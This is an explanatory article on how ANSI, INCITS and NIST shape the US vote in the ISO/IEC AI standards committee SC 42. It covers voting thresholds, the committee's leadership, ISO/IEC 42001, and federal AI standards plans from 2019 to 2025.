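# ANSI and US participation in international AI standards

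## How an American position becomes an international vote

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private nonprofit organisation that coordinates voluntary technical standards in the United States and represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish standards that companies and regulators use worldwide. The two run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, and one of its subcommittees, SC 42, writes their international standards on artificial intelligence. ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, which is its administrative office. A separate group under the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) decides how the United States votes there. This process is much older than SC 42, and it is the same for AI standards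 as for standards on identity cards or the C programming language.

### Standards and how they gain force

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements, definitions or methods. It lets people who have never met make parts that fit together, compare test results, or mean the same thing by the same word. Many standards describe products, but according to ANSI's institutional history, since the 2000s they have also covered performance, processes and the people who do the work.

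A standard is voluntary if its existence alone does not oblige anyone to follow it. A voluntary consensus standard must also be developed through an open process in which the interested parties reach general agreement. Consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a matter of substance and that the participants have tried to reconcile conflicting views, even if they do not all agree.

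A voluntary standard can become binding. A company must comply with any standard named in a contract it signs, including a contract to supply a government agency. Regulators can also incorporate a standard by reference, which means that the regulation cites the document instead of reprinting it. The standard then binds everyone the regulation covers. This is awkward because standards are often copyrighted and sold by their developers. When the White House budget office revised its standards policy, some commenters wanted every incorporated standard to be free on the internet. Others defended the existing law and pointed out that many developers already posted read-only copies. Under a 2014 rule of the Office of the Federal Register, an agency need not publish the standard for free, but it must summarise it and explain how people can get it.

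International standards can also enter law through trade rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives them special status, and a US trade statute requires federal agencies to consider them and, where appropriate, base their own standards on them. A vote in an ISO committee can therefore affect what an American regulator later writes.

### ANSI and the federal rules

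In 1916 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers invited four other societies to help set up an impartial national body that would coordinate standards development and end confusion about which standards to accept. The four societies covered mechanical, civil and mining engineering and the testing of materials. The five societies then brought in the federal departments of War, Navy and Commerce, and together they formed the American Engineering Standards Committee. ANSI (2018) dates its founding to October 19, 1918. In its first year the committee had an annual budget of $7,500 and one staff member, on loan from the mechanical engineers. It approved its first standard, on pipe threads, a year later.

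The committee changed its name several times. As the American Standards Association, it joined the standards bodies of 25 countries in 1946 to form ISO, and in 1969 it became ANSI. It began administering JTC 1 in 1987, and ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) still gave ANSI's New York office as the address of the JTC 1 secretariat.

According to IEEE, the engineering association, ANSI accredits the procedures of organisations that write standards, approves their output as American National Standards, and represents US interests abroad. ANSI does not write standards itself. Accreditation concerns how a developer reaches its decisions, so it does not mean that ANSI has checked the technical quality of the resulting standard.

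Federal law gives this private system much of its influence. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of developing their own. This wrote into law an existing policy from Circular A-119, an Office of Management and Budget instruction to agencies. The Act also added reporting duties for agencies and authorised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to coordinate conformity assessment, which checks whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

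Under the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), agencies should strongly prefer voluntary consensus standards to "government-unique" ones, both when they regulate and when they buy. They may make exceptions if no such standard exists, or if using one would be unlawful or impractical. Using a private standard counts as impractical if, for example, it would serve the agency's needs less well than an alternative. Agencies may also use private standards that did not come out of a full consensus process, which many commenters wanted for emerging technologies. The Circular also encourages agencies to participate fully in private standards work, including in votes and in the governance of standards bodies.

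These exceptions leave agencies a good deal of room, since each agency judges for itself what meets its needs. ANSI's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Revised Circular A-119* (2016) likewise says only that agencies are to "consider" private standards whenever possible. The law makes private standards the default, but an agency with a good reason can still write its own rule.

The US government takes part in this system but does not run it. In June 2026, NIST announced that it would buy a one-year INCITS membership from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, according to a federal notice reposted by Govly (2026). The membership includes a seat on the executive board and access to the AI committee. China's member of ISO, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government agency, and Japan's is part of the economy ministry, so the state holds the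 national vote in both countries. In the United States, a federal department that wants a particular vote has to persuade a committee on which companies also sit.

### From a company expert to the US vote

Only national bodies vote in ISO, so an engineer at a US company who thinks a draft AI standard defines a key term badly has to raise the objection through a US Technical Advisory Group, or US TAG. A US TAG is the ANSI-accredited group that settles the American position for a particular international committee. INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups* shows which group covers which part of JTC 1. INCITS committees cover most of the subcommittees, outside bodies cover a few, and three have no assigned US group. For SC 42, the group is INCITS/Artificial Intelligence.

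Membership is open to anyone with a direct and material interest who counts as American under ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025). That includes companies based in the United States, government bodies, citizens, permanent residents and the US branches of foreign companies, so the "American" position can include the views of firms headquartered elsewhere. The group may charge fees but must have a procedure for waiving or reducing them, and it cannot require members to belong to any other organisation.

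ANSI also requires balance among interests, and a group's administrator must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. No single interest may dominate, but nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party claims in writing that it has occurred. The safeguard is therefore weakest where the under-represented side has no one present to complain. ANSI's routine supervision is mainly paperwork. ANSI (2025) warned administrators that failing to file their annual report, compliance form and membership list by January 31, 2026 could put their accreditation at risk.

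Once in the group, the engineer drafts a comment, ideally with replacement wording, and the group discusses it and votes. Each group may write its own procedures within ANSI's criteria, as INCITS has done, but ANSI's model rules show how a vote typically works. A member can vote yes, yes with comments, no with reasons, or abstain with a reason. A position on a technical draft needs approval from two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions. The group must try to resolve every objection, and it reports the unresolved ones to all members, who can then change their votes.

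ANSI's guidelines also indicate how the United States should normally vote. If the draft matches an existing American standard, the vote should be yes. If it would create an unnecessary barrier to trade or impede innovation, the vote should be no, with reasons. If the US group cannot agree, the United States should abstain. Under the model rules, a group that splits 18 to 12 has no position, because 60% in favour is not enough. A minority of the group can therefore cause the United States to abstain.

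The administrator then sends ANSI the result, a summary of the votes, and any unresolved objections. ANSI, as the official member, passes the position to ISO. A group member who thinks the group broke its procedures can appeal, but an appeal does not automatically delay the vote if waiting would make the United States miss the international deadline.

At the international level, each country has one vote, whatever the size of its economy or its AI industry. The United States belongs to ISO through ANSI and to the IEC through an ANSI committee, but in a joint committee it sends one delegation and casts one vote.

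The engineer may have more influence in the international working group that writes the draft, because an expert who gets the definition changed there does not need to win a vote on it two years later. A US TAG can nominate experts to these groups. They act in a personal capacity, not as formal representatives of their country, though they are advised to keep in close contact with their national body.

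### Stages and thresholds

The rules for the international part changed in 2026. A letter from ISO (2026) announced a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, to replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements, and set October 5, 2026 as the date on which it would take effect. In that edition, ISO/IEC (2026) distinguish participating members, or P-members, which have a duty to vote, from observers, which may attend and comment. A standard passes through these stages:

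| Stage | Document | What happens | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at least five that approve and commit experts (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Consensus on the draft |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
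| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | The two tests described below |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote over six weeks | The same two tests |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | |

A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. The chair can also skip the committee stage if the experts already agree. A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, which is a long time in a field that moves as fast as AI, and is cancelled automatically if it misses that deadline. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

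An enquiry draft or a final draft is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from countries that are not P-members of the committee, are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

In a hypothetical committee with 30 P-members, 18 vote yes, six vote no and six, including the United States, abstain. Six countries that are not P-members also vote, four in favour and two against. The draft passes the first test with 18 of 24 P-member votes, or 75%. If abstentions counted as votes cast, it would have 18 of 30, or 60%, and fail. The draft fails the second test because eight of the 30 votes cast by all countries, or 26.7%, are negative.

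Suppose one of the two outside countries voting no gave no technical reasons. Its vote is not counted, which leaves seven negatives out of 29, or 24.1%, and the draft passes. If the United States had voted no with technical reasons instead of abstaining, there would again be eight negatives out of 30, and the draft would fail. One country can decide a close ballot, but only if many others already object.

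The second test, that no more than one-quarter of the votes are against, is often the harder one. When only P-members vote, it means that at least three-quarters must be in favour, so the two-thirds rule adds nothing. Opponents can stop a draft with just over a quarter of the votes, which is one reason so much of the bargaining happens earlier, in the working groups and at the committee stage.

### The secretariat and the advisory group

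People often confuse the US TAG with an American-run secretariat because ANSI's name appears on both. The US TAG argues the American case by settling the country's position, picking its delegates and nominating its experts. A secretariat serves the whole committee. It circulates drafts, compiles comments, organises meetings, records decisions and keeps projects on schedule. ISO and IEC allocate each secretariat to a national body, which must run it in a "purely international capacity", setting its national position aside.

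The secretariat also nominates the committee's chair. For a subcommittee, the parent committee must approve the nominee by a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. The chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate to the same committee.

At the committee stage, the chair, in consultation with the secretariat, judges whether the members have reached consensus and whether an objection is serious enough to count as sustained opposition. If two P-members disagree with a proposal to move a committee draft forward, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. National bodies can also appeal.

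The rules separate running an international committee from forming the US position on its work, but the same people can take part in both. ANSI expects an American chair to take part in the corresponding US TAG, and that group can recommend American candidates for chair and, when asked, help a US secretariat resolve comments on drafts. If the TAG dissolves, the United States gives up both its P-membership and any secretariat it holds on that committee. Running a secretariat gives a country some influence over the pace and order of the work, but not a second vote.

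## 2017 to 2023: the United States takes the lead of the AI committee

JTC 1 created SC 42 in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair in the same resolution. Heather Benko of ANSI became committee manager, the person who runs the secretariat. The United States therefore held the committee's two main offices before the committee first met.

### Approval and structure

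JTC 1 could not set up a subcommittee on its own authority, so the management boards of ISO and the IEC considered the proposal in November 2017. ISO's board excluded "societal concerns" from the new committee's work. Delegates discussed the exclusion at the committee's first meeting, in Beijing from April 18 to 20, 2018. They accepted that the term was very broad and partly outside JTC 1's remit, but asked ISO to lift the exclusion (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

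ISO's board agreed. The IEC replied that it had nothing to change because its original approval had included societal concerns, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The two boards finished establishing the committee in May 2018. A year later, in Dublin, SC 42 approved a project on ethical and societal concerns.

ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described Diab, the committee's American chair, as a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A chair has no vote, so his appointment gave neither country an extra vote in ballots.

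Diab is still chair, and in June 2026 ISO listed his term as running to the end of 2027. An older copy of the same ISO page listed it as ending in 2024, so his term has been renewed at least once. He will have chaired the committee for about ten years when the current term ends. Benko was still committee manager in September 2025.

Each working group has a convenor who leads its meetings. The Beijing meeting set up one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups. Experts from China, Ireland and Japan convened the study groups on computational approaches, trustworthiness and use cases, respectively. By April 2019 all three had become working groups with the same convenors. The United States led the working group on data, which took over an older JTC 1 programme on big data.

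| Working group | Subject | Convenor's country, November 2024 | Convenor's country, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Canada | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | United States | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China | China |

WG 1 is the only working group whose leadership passed to another country. In 2025, Marta Janczarski of Ireland succeeded Paul Cotton of Canada, who had led the group since it began. SC 42 also runs six joint groups with other committees, on testing, health, functional safety, language processing, certification and finance. The only American among their convenors on the September 2025 list helps lead the finance group on behalf of ISO's financial services committee.

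### The INCITS AI committee

INCITS set up its AI committee in 2018. By late 2020 its members were meeting online once a month, with smaller standing groups for technical discussion. Members can just follow the work or also comment on drafts, and all of them may attend SC 42's international meetings, according to INCITS.

INCITS's committee page, *AI*, lists four officers, all from companies. Rohit Israni of CertientAI is chair, Lenora Zimmerman of Google is vice chair, Michael Thieme of Accenture is secretary, and John Calhoon of Microsoft is international representative. Israni already chaired the committee in 2020, when he worked at Intel.

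Companies also lead the INCITS Executive Board, which decides US positions for JTC 1 as a whole. INCITS's *EB* lists Laura Lindsay of Microsoft as chair and Anish Karmarkar of Amazon Web Services as vice chair. In January 2026 ISO's management board appointed Lindsay, ANSI's nominee, to chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to the Japanese Standards Association's bilingual edition of *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

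The wider membership is more varied, but companies are still the majority. In April 2024, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* listed 42 participants:

- About 27 were companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some were US branches of foreign firms, such as Nokia of America.
- Five were federal bodies: NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.
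- Two were universities, George Mason and San Jose State.
- One was a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports research on threats to humanity's survival.
- The other seven included ANSI itself, the Consumer Technology Association and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list, although the vice chair now comes from Google.

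If each of the 42 participants had one vote and all of them voted, a US position on a technical draft would need 28 votes, or two-thirds. The companies would have 27. The federal bodies, the universities and BERI would together have eight of the 15 votes needed to block a position. In practice companies often disagree with each other, so a small group can still affect the result, but it needs allies from industry.

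### The cost of taking part

Any organisation or individual can join INCITS by signing an agreement and paying the fees, according to INCITS. INCITS (2007) set the 2008 fee for a technical committee at $1,200 per organisation. *DPP Membership Fees*, a more recent INCITS price list for a different committee, lists a fee of $8,500 for companies with revenue above $10 million.

NIST paid about $50,800 for its 2026 INCITS membership, according to Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership* (2025). That price covers more than the AI committee. Govly lists the Executive Board and at least seven technical committees in the membership NIST sought in June 2026. These sums would be negligible for a large technology company but noticeable for a small charity or an independent researcher.

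Time is probably the larger burden. In September 2025, SC 42 had 61 active projects and more than 800 experts. It holds week-long full meetings about twice a year, recently in cities including Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. A person who wants to change one definition may have to follow a draft for three years. Companies can pay staff to do this, while most advocacy groups and academics have to fit it around other work.

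ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023(2024)* (2024), the American edition of the committee's standard on managing AI, is 64 pages long and costs €285.94 before tax. Members of the public who want to know what a certified company has promised to do must buy it or rely on a summary.

Together, these costs support the criticism that the system is open in principle but favours large firms. INCITS defended its fees when it raised them for 2008, saying that it regretted the increase but remained the "most cost effective forum" for influencing JTC 1. The standards bodies can also point to ANSI's rule on fee waivers and to online attendance, which now saves about half of the roughly 250 people at a typical SC 42 meeting the cost of travel.

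SC 42's main terminology standard is free to download, and at a meeting in April 2024 members asked for a planned amendment to be free as well. They also approved a proposal for a handbook to help small businesses apply the management standard.

SC 42's leaders described involving consumer and societal groups as a challenge. They responded by reaching out to countries and international organisations. In the year to September 2025, the number of participating countries grew by about 15% to 75, a third of which were developing countries. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, are among the organisations with liaison status, which lets them see documents and contribute to the work but not vote.

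These measures broaden participation in the international committee more than in the American one. A new member country does not help a US consumer group that cannot spare someone for monthly meetings, and a foreign trade union has no part in deciding the US vote. Fee waivers would help the consumer group more directly, but they do not pay for anyone's time.

### What the American posts can decide

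As chair, Diab judges when members have reached consensus and prepares the committee's business plan. He also designed the template that its groups use for annual planning. He and Benko, the committee manager, serve on the small group that drafts the resolutions at each meeting, and people in their positions learn early what other countries want.

Members make the decisions, however, and in 2024 they repeatedly overrode US objections. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) list the countries that objected to each decision. The US delegation objected to opening ballots on five proposed documents, but the committee opened all five.

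| Meeting in 2024 | Proposed document | Countries objecting |
|---|---|---|
| April, Seoul | Guidance on lightweight AI systems | United States |
| October, Versailles | Framework for describing machine learning models | United Kingdom, United States |
| October, Versailles | Removing identifying details from data used in machine learning | United States |
| October, Versailles | Reliability assessment of AI systems | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
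| October, Versailles | Quality of the data that generative AI produces | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

In each case the committee instructed Benko, who works for ANSI, to open a ballot that the American delegation opposed. The resolutions do not give the reasons for the objections. A proposal still has to win its ballot, and at least three of the five did. The work programme in September 2025 included lightweight AI, model description and the output of generative AI.

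The members can also tell the chair what to say. In April 2024, another JTC 1 subcommittee proposed its own standard for testing machine learning systems. SC 42 approved written guidance for Diab and Benko to use when JTC 1 considered the proposal. They were to say that SC 42 preferred that the project not go ahead, because it overlapped with existing work, and that a joint group should handle it if it went ahead.

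Project editors may have more effect on a standard than the chair, since they prepare each draft and work through the comments on it. In October 2018, SC 42 approved its first three reports on trustworthiness and gave two of them American editors, Jutta Williams for bias and Orit Levin for the general overview. Six years later, the committee re-appointed editors for 27 projects. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each had four of these posts, while the United States had two, both held by Stephen Kwan.

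These counts do not measure national influence exactly, because editors and convenors are also supposed to serve the whole group, and American experts can win arguments in groups that other countries lead. But the counts do show that the United States, which holds the chair and the secretariat, does not control the drafting to a similar degree. In a ballot, it is one of 49 P-members.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as an example

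The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, went through this whole process. At a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group to consider a standard for AI management systems. In April 2020, members approved a study justifying the project, and that October they approved a project plan. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023.

ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) announced the result with a headline crediting the United States with leading the effort. The claim has some basis, since an American chaired the committee and ANSI ran its secretariat. But WG 1 drafted the text, and a Canadian convened that group throughout the project. "Led" therefore describes the American role in the committee better than it describes the American role in writing this text.

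INCITS then adopted the standard for the United States, publishing it as INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001 on July 29, 2024, about seven months after the international edition. Adoption made it an American National Standard, but compliance is still voluntary. The text is identical to the international edition, so a US company that already complied with that edition did not have to change anything.

The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It requires them to set up, maintain and continually improve an AI management system. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* defines such a system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. An organisation has to write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit its own performance and correct the problems it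 finds.

For example, a hospital that uses AI to prioritise X-rays would have to identify what could go wrong, choose safeguards and check that staff follow them. The standard sets no limit on how many urgent cases the software may miss. It also sets no minimum accuracy for a model, prohibits no particular output and does not require a model to pass any test of dangerous abilities.

This is because it is a management standard. ISO has long published such standards for areas such as quality and information security, and they work for very different organisations because they regulate procedures and leave most targets to the organisation. An auditor can check whether a company has assessed a risk and acted on its own findings, but two companies could both earn a certificate even if one's chatbot gives harmful advice far more often than the other's. SC 42 did not publish requirements for the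 auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, until July 2025.

Other SC 42 projects deal with how AI systems behave. *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024) lists published work on the robustness of neural networks and on measuring how well a model classifies things. It also lists two projects on testing AI systems that were still working drafts two months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. Organisations could therefore adopt the management standard well before SC 42 had finished its guidance on testing AI systems.

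Part of that gap has since closed. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reported that two standards in the resulting series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, had advanced to publication and that they refer to its benchmarks. SC 42 published its main terminology standard in 2022 and then began amending it to cover generative AI. In April 2024, members gave that project 36 months and set October 2026 as the target publication date.

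## 2019 to 2025: ANSI and NIST divide the work

Federal bodies hold few seats on the INCITS AI committee, but presidents of both parties wanted AI standards to serve national goals. Donald Trump in 2019 and Joe Biden in 2023 each ordered a plan for this, and NIST wrote both. In 2025 Trump's second administration included standards in a broader AI plan. ANSI commented each time on behalf of the private standards system.

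### The 2019 engagement plan

In an order of February 11, 2019, Trump told agencies to ensure that technical standards reflected federal priorities for innovation and public trust in AI, and directed NIST to plan how agencies should help write those standards. On May 1, NIST requested information, and ANSI replied in June on behalf of its members. According to ANSI (2019), the subjects were the current state of AI standards, the challenges and opportunities, and the priority areas for federal involvement.

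The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the trade association that sells INCITS memberships, also replied. ITI (2019) argued that leadership in technology comes from industry, but that the government should take part in standards work and support it because it would be a major customer for the results.

NIST delivered its plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), that August. The plan called for the government to play an "active and purpose-driven role" but accepted that federal involvement would not be enough without companies and universities. It ranked four levels of involvement. An agency can monitor a standard by following its progress, participate by commenting on drafts, influence it by supplying expertise and working with the main players, or lead by running a group or editing the text. NIST advised agencies to get involved early, when members settle a project's scope and leadership.

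NIST deliberately did not name a preferred standards organisation for agencies to work in. It reasoned that each agency has its own needs and that new groups keep starting work on AI. The plan mentioned SC 42 but did not give it priority over other standards bodies.

ANSI summarised NIST's four recommendations as better coordination among agencies, research on how to put trustworthiness into standards, more public-private partnerships, and strategic work with other countries. As part of the first, NIST wanted agencies to train staff for standards work and promote them for doing it. Without such rewards, a federal engineer has little reason to stay with a long project. According to NIST, a congressional committee later told the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, to report within 180 days on its efforts to create that career path.

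### The 2024 draft and ANSI's reply

In Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, Biden asked the Commerce Department for a plan to promote and develop AI standards around the world. NIST released a draft on April 29, 2024, and accepted public comments until June 2 (NIST, 2024).

The draft ranked subjects by how urgently they needed a standard and whether the science was ready. In *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, Miller (2024) reported NIST's warning that a standard written before the science was ready could be unhelpful or even incoherent. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller that people had called for American leadership on AI standards for years without making clear what they wanted to standardise. She found the ranking useful because it listed specific subjects and gave each something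 close to a readiness level.

The final version, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), has three tiers:

- **Urgent and ready:** terminology, testing methods, ways to show where digital content came from, risk management, security and privacy, the information developers share about their systems, training data, and incident response.
- **Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity:** measuring the resources that AI models consume, checking conformity with other standards, and shared datasets for testing.
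- **Needed, but requiring foundational research:** explaining AI outputs, arranging how people and AI systems work together, and comparing the performance of AI hardware.

The tiers are rough, because a subject in the first tier can include questions that are not ready at all. NIST thought general testing methods and tests for bias had a good scientific basis. It was less sure about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and about which methods work best for safety risks. Under this plan, developers could agree on what "red-teaming" means before they agreed on how to do it.

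NIST also thought process standards were especially important while good measurements were missing. That helps explain why it put risk management, including ISO/IEC 42001, in the top tier.

ANSI replied on May 31, 2024, with what it described as a coordinated response for the standards community (ANSI, 2024). It wanted private organisations to keep leading, with the government as one participant, and asked that standards that apply across sectors get priority. It also offered to convene a standards collaborative, in which ANSI brings interested organisations together to coordinate work in a field.

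### The dispute over technical reports

ANSI and NIST disagreed about the technical reports published by SC 42, the committee whose secretariat ANSI runs. These reports survey a subject and set no requirements. NIST stated in a draft that they had seldom led to usable standards, and ANSI objected with counterexamples. The answer affects where agencies should send their experts, because working on reports that don't lead to usable standards would waste their time.

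NIST softened the sentence in the final plan to acknowledge that the reports inform later work, "though not all have led directly to operationalizable standards". This claim is easier to defend but much weaker, since a single report that hadn't led directly to such a standard would make it true.

NIST's own list of SC 42 projects gives some support to both sides. Of the 28 documents that the committee had published by June 2024, 11 were technical reports. Judging by their titles, at least four of these had follow-up projects:

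| Subject | Technical report published | Follow-up project | Status of follow-up in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of neural networks | 2021 | Methods for assessing robustness | One part published in 2023, another in development |
| Bias | 2021 | Treatment of unwanted bias in machine learning | In development |
| Ethical and societal concerns | 2022 | Guidance on addressing the concerns | In development |
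| Functional safety | 2024 | Requirements, guidance and examples | In development |

The reports led to further work, as ANSI argued. But only one of the four had a published follow-up, and the report on bias was already three years old. A company that wanted a method it could apply in 2024 had good reason to be as impatient as NIST.

NIST's final plan kept a broader criticism, that only three of the 28 published documents and four of the 33 in development focused on measurement. None covered how to measure the effects on society of AI systems in use. This gap matters more than the fate of the technical reports, because a standard cannot set a meaningful limit on a system's errors until people agree on how to count them.

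### What else the final plan changed

NIST received 57 comments on the draft, so the changes cannot all be attributed to ANSI. According to NIST, the other commenters included business groups such as BSA and the Business Roundtable, and Conjecture and Control AI, two organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Two passages in the final plan adopt ANSI's wording. One describes the federal government as "simply one of many stakeholders and participants" in standards work and refers readers to ANSI's strategy for the US system. The other, a footnote, defines the activities the plan covers, from developing a standard to applying it.

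NIST also became more cautious about regulation. It wrote in the draft, as Miller quoted it, that regulations "will" require some AI standards, but changed this to "may" in the final version.

NIST left the proposed collaborative out of its list of priority actions for the government. Instead, it planned to convene periodic meetings of government standards experts, and some of the meetings would be open to companies and civil society. It also called for agencies to give staff more time and better incentives for standards work, encourage researchers with federal grants to take part, and use foreign aid to train participants from partner countries.

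NIST accepted ANSI's principle that the private sector should lead standards work, but it still planned a larger federal presence in the committees and in the research behind their standards.

### The July 2024 session

On July 17, 2024, ANSI held a brainstorming session on AI and machine learning under a cooperative agreement with NIST, as ANSI (2024) had announced in June. The agreement supported a 2023 government strategy on standards for critical and emerging technologies.

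The participants came from industry, standards developers, government and academia. ANSI's *AI & Machine Learning Brainstorming Session* (2024) shows that they discussed healthcare, manufacturing and how public-private partnerships could help. They also considered what information about standards people already share. ANSI's *What Information is Being Shared Today?* (2024) included roadmaps that list a field's existing standards, identify gaps and help organisations avoid duplicating work.

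ANSI judged readiness by its own five phases, set out in *Standards Readiness Phases* (Bernat, 2024): premature, exploratory, planning, development and implementation. NIST's tiers depend on need and on the state of the science, while ANSI's phases also track what people in the field are doing about standards. In the premature phase, for example, nobody is discussing standards yet.

The session contributed to a report, *Enabling Standards Development Through Public-Private Partnerships*, which covers five partnership models, several examples and readiness phases. ANSI (2025) later wrote that such partnerships need a clear mission, motivated partners, a governance system and committed resources. These results concern how to organise cooperation, so they would help an agency set up a joint project on AI in hospitals, for example, but not decide which test of a diagnostic model to standardise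 first.

### New leadership and a new plan in 2025

Laurie Locascio headed NIST when it published the global plan. According to an event programme (NIST, 2024), she gave the keynote address on the government's standards strategy in September 2024, and Mary Saunders of ANSI spoke on a panel about partnerships. In January 2025 Locascio became president and chief executive of ANSI.

The move gave ANSI a leader with inside knowledge of the government's plans. It may make cooperation easier, but it also makes the two organisations less likely to challenge each other's assumptions. It did not change how the United States votes in SC 42.

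Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). NIST's progress report to the president was due the same month, 180 days after it published the global plan. Although the plan stemmed from the revoked order, NIST kept it and in April reissued *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* with what Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) called "minor editorial updates".

On January 23 Trump signed an order calling for a new AI Action Plan, and the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. ANSI (2025) announced its response on March 14. ANSI again asked that the private sector lead, that the federal government prioritize cross-sector standards, and that NIST help coordinate agencies' needs. It also wanted agencies, where feasible, to support their technical experts throughout the development of a standard.

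ANSI offered to connect the White House with organisations working on AI in particular industries. Its letter listed 27 standards developers that had reported such work, in fields including dentistry, nuclear power, cars and banking. It also mentioned groups outside the formal system, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop advanced AI.

After Biden's order, NIST set up the AI Safety Institute to build the science needed for safe AI. In June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it the added task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Despite the new name, CAISI is not an accredited standards developer. It evaluates advanced models and can contribute research to standards, but a committee such as SC 42 has to agree on the text.

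The White House published its Action Plan on July 23. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted the main passages on standards the same day. They overlap with ANSI's requests in some places and differ in others:

| ANSI's request in March | What the Action Plan adopted in July |
|---|---|
| Private leadership, with government taking part | NIST and other agencies lead several efforts, working with industry and academia |
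| Priority for cross-sector standards | Separate efforts for areas such as healthcare, energy and agriculture |
| Standards for data quality | Recommendations on minimum quality for scientific data used to train AI |
| Standards for security | New standards for high-security data centres, and AI included in standards for responding to cyber incidents |
| Coordination by NIST | A leading role for NIST in several efforts, but no general coordinating role in the passages ANSI quoted |
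| Continuous support for agencies' experts | No commitment in the passages ANSI quoted |

The overlap does not prove that ANSI influenced the Action Plan, since many others had replied and data quality and security were obvious subjects. The clearest difference is that ANSI wanted agencies to join work led by private organisations, whereas the Action Plan often told an agency to start the work and bring in companies. The Action Plan also called for "national standards" in particular industries, while NIST's global plan had preferred international standards over domestic ones where possible.

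In the Action Plan, the administration wanted to use the US position in international bodies to argue for AI governance that would "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". To do this in SC 42, federal officials would have to persuade first the INCITS committee and then other countries.

ANSI sets out its own long-term goals for the private system in the United States Standards Strategy, which dates from 2005. ANSI updates the strategy every five years through a public-private process, most recently with the 2025 edition. It covers competitiveness, health and safety, and trade in all industries. The strategy guides standards organisations but, unlike the Action Plan, does not assign tasks to agencies.

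### The case for more federal direction

According to NIST, some other governments tell their industries which standards to develop, pay for national delegations and host meetings, which gives them more leverage over the results. In its comments on the 2024 draft, TechNet, an association of technology executives, warned that hostile countries were trying to set international AI standards. It argued that NIST should play "a leading role" in setting consistent safeguards worldwide.

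The private system also arguably favors the companies that dominate the INCITS AI committee. They have good reasons to agree on terminology that makes their products easier to sell, but less reason to pay for a test that might show those products to be unsafe. Federal money could pay for research on such tests, and for academics and consumer groups to take part in standards work. NIST would need more money to do this. Toner told Miller that NIST was "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and that its buildings were falling apart.

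ANSI argued that because most standards are voluntary, they work only if companies find them useful, and that companies know more than officials about how they build and use AI. It also pointed out that models change quickly and that agencies save money when they can cite a private standard instead of writing their own. A system more independent of government is also steadier. Between January and July 2025, a new administration revoked the previous president's AI order, renamed the AI Safety Institute and set new aims for international work. If federal officials had directed the American side of SC 42, its positions could have changed just as abruptly, halfway through a project.

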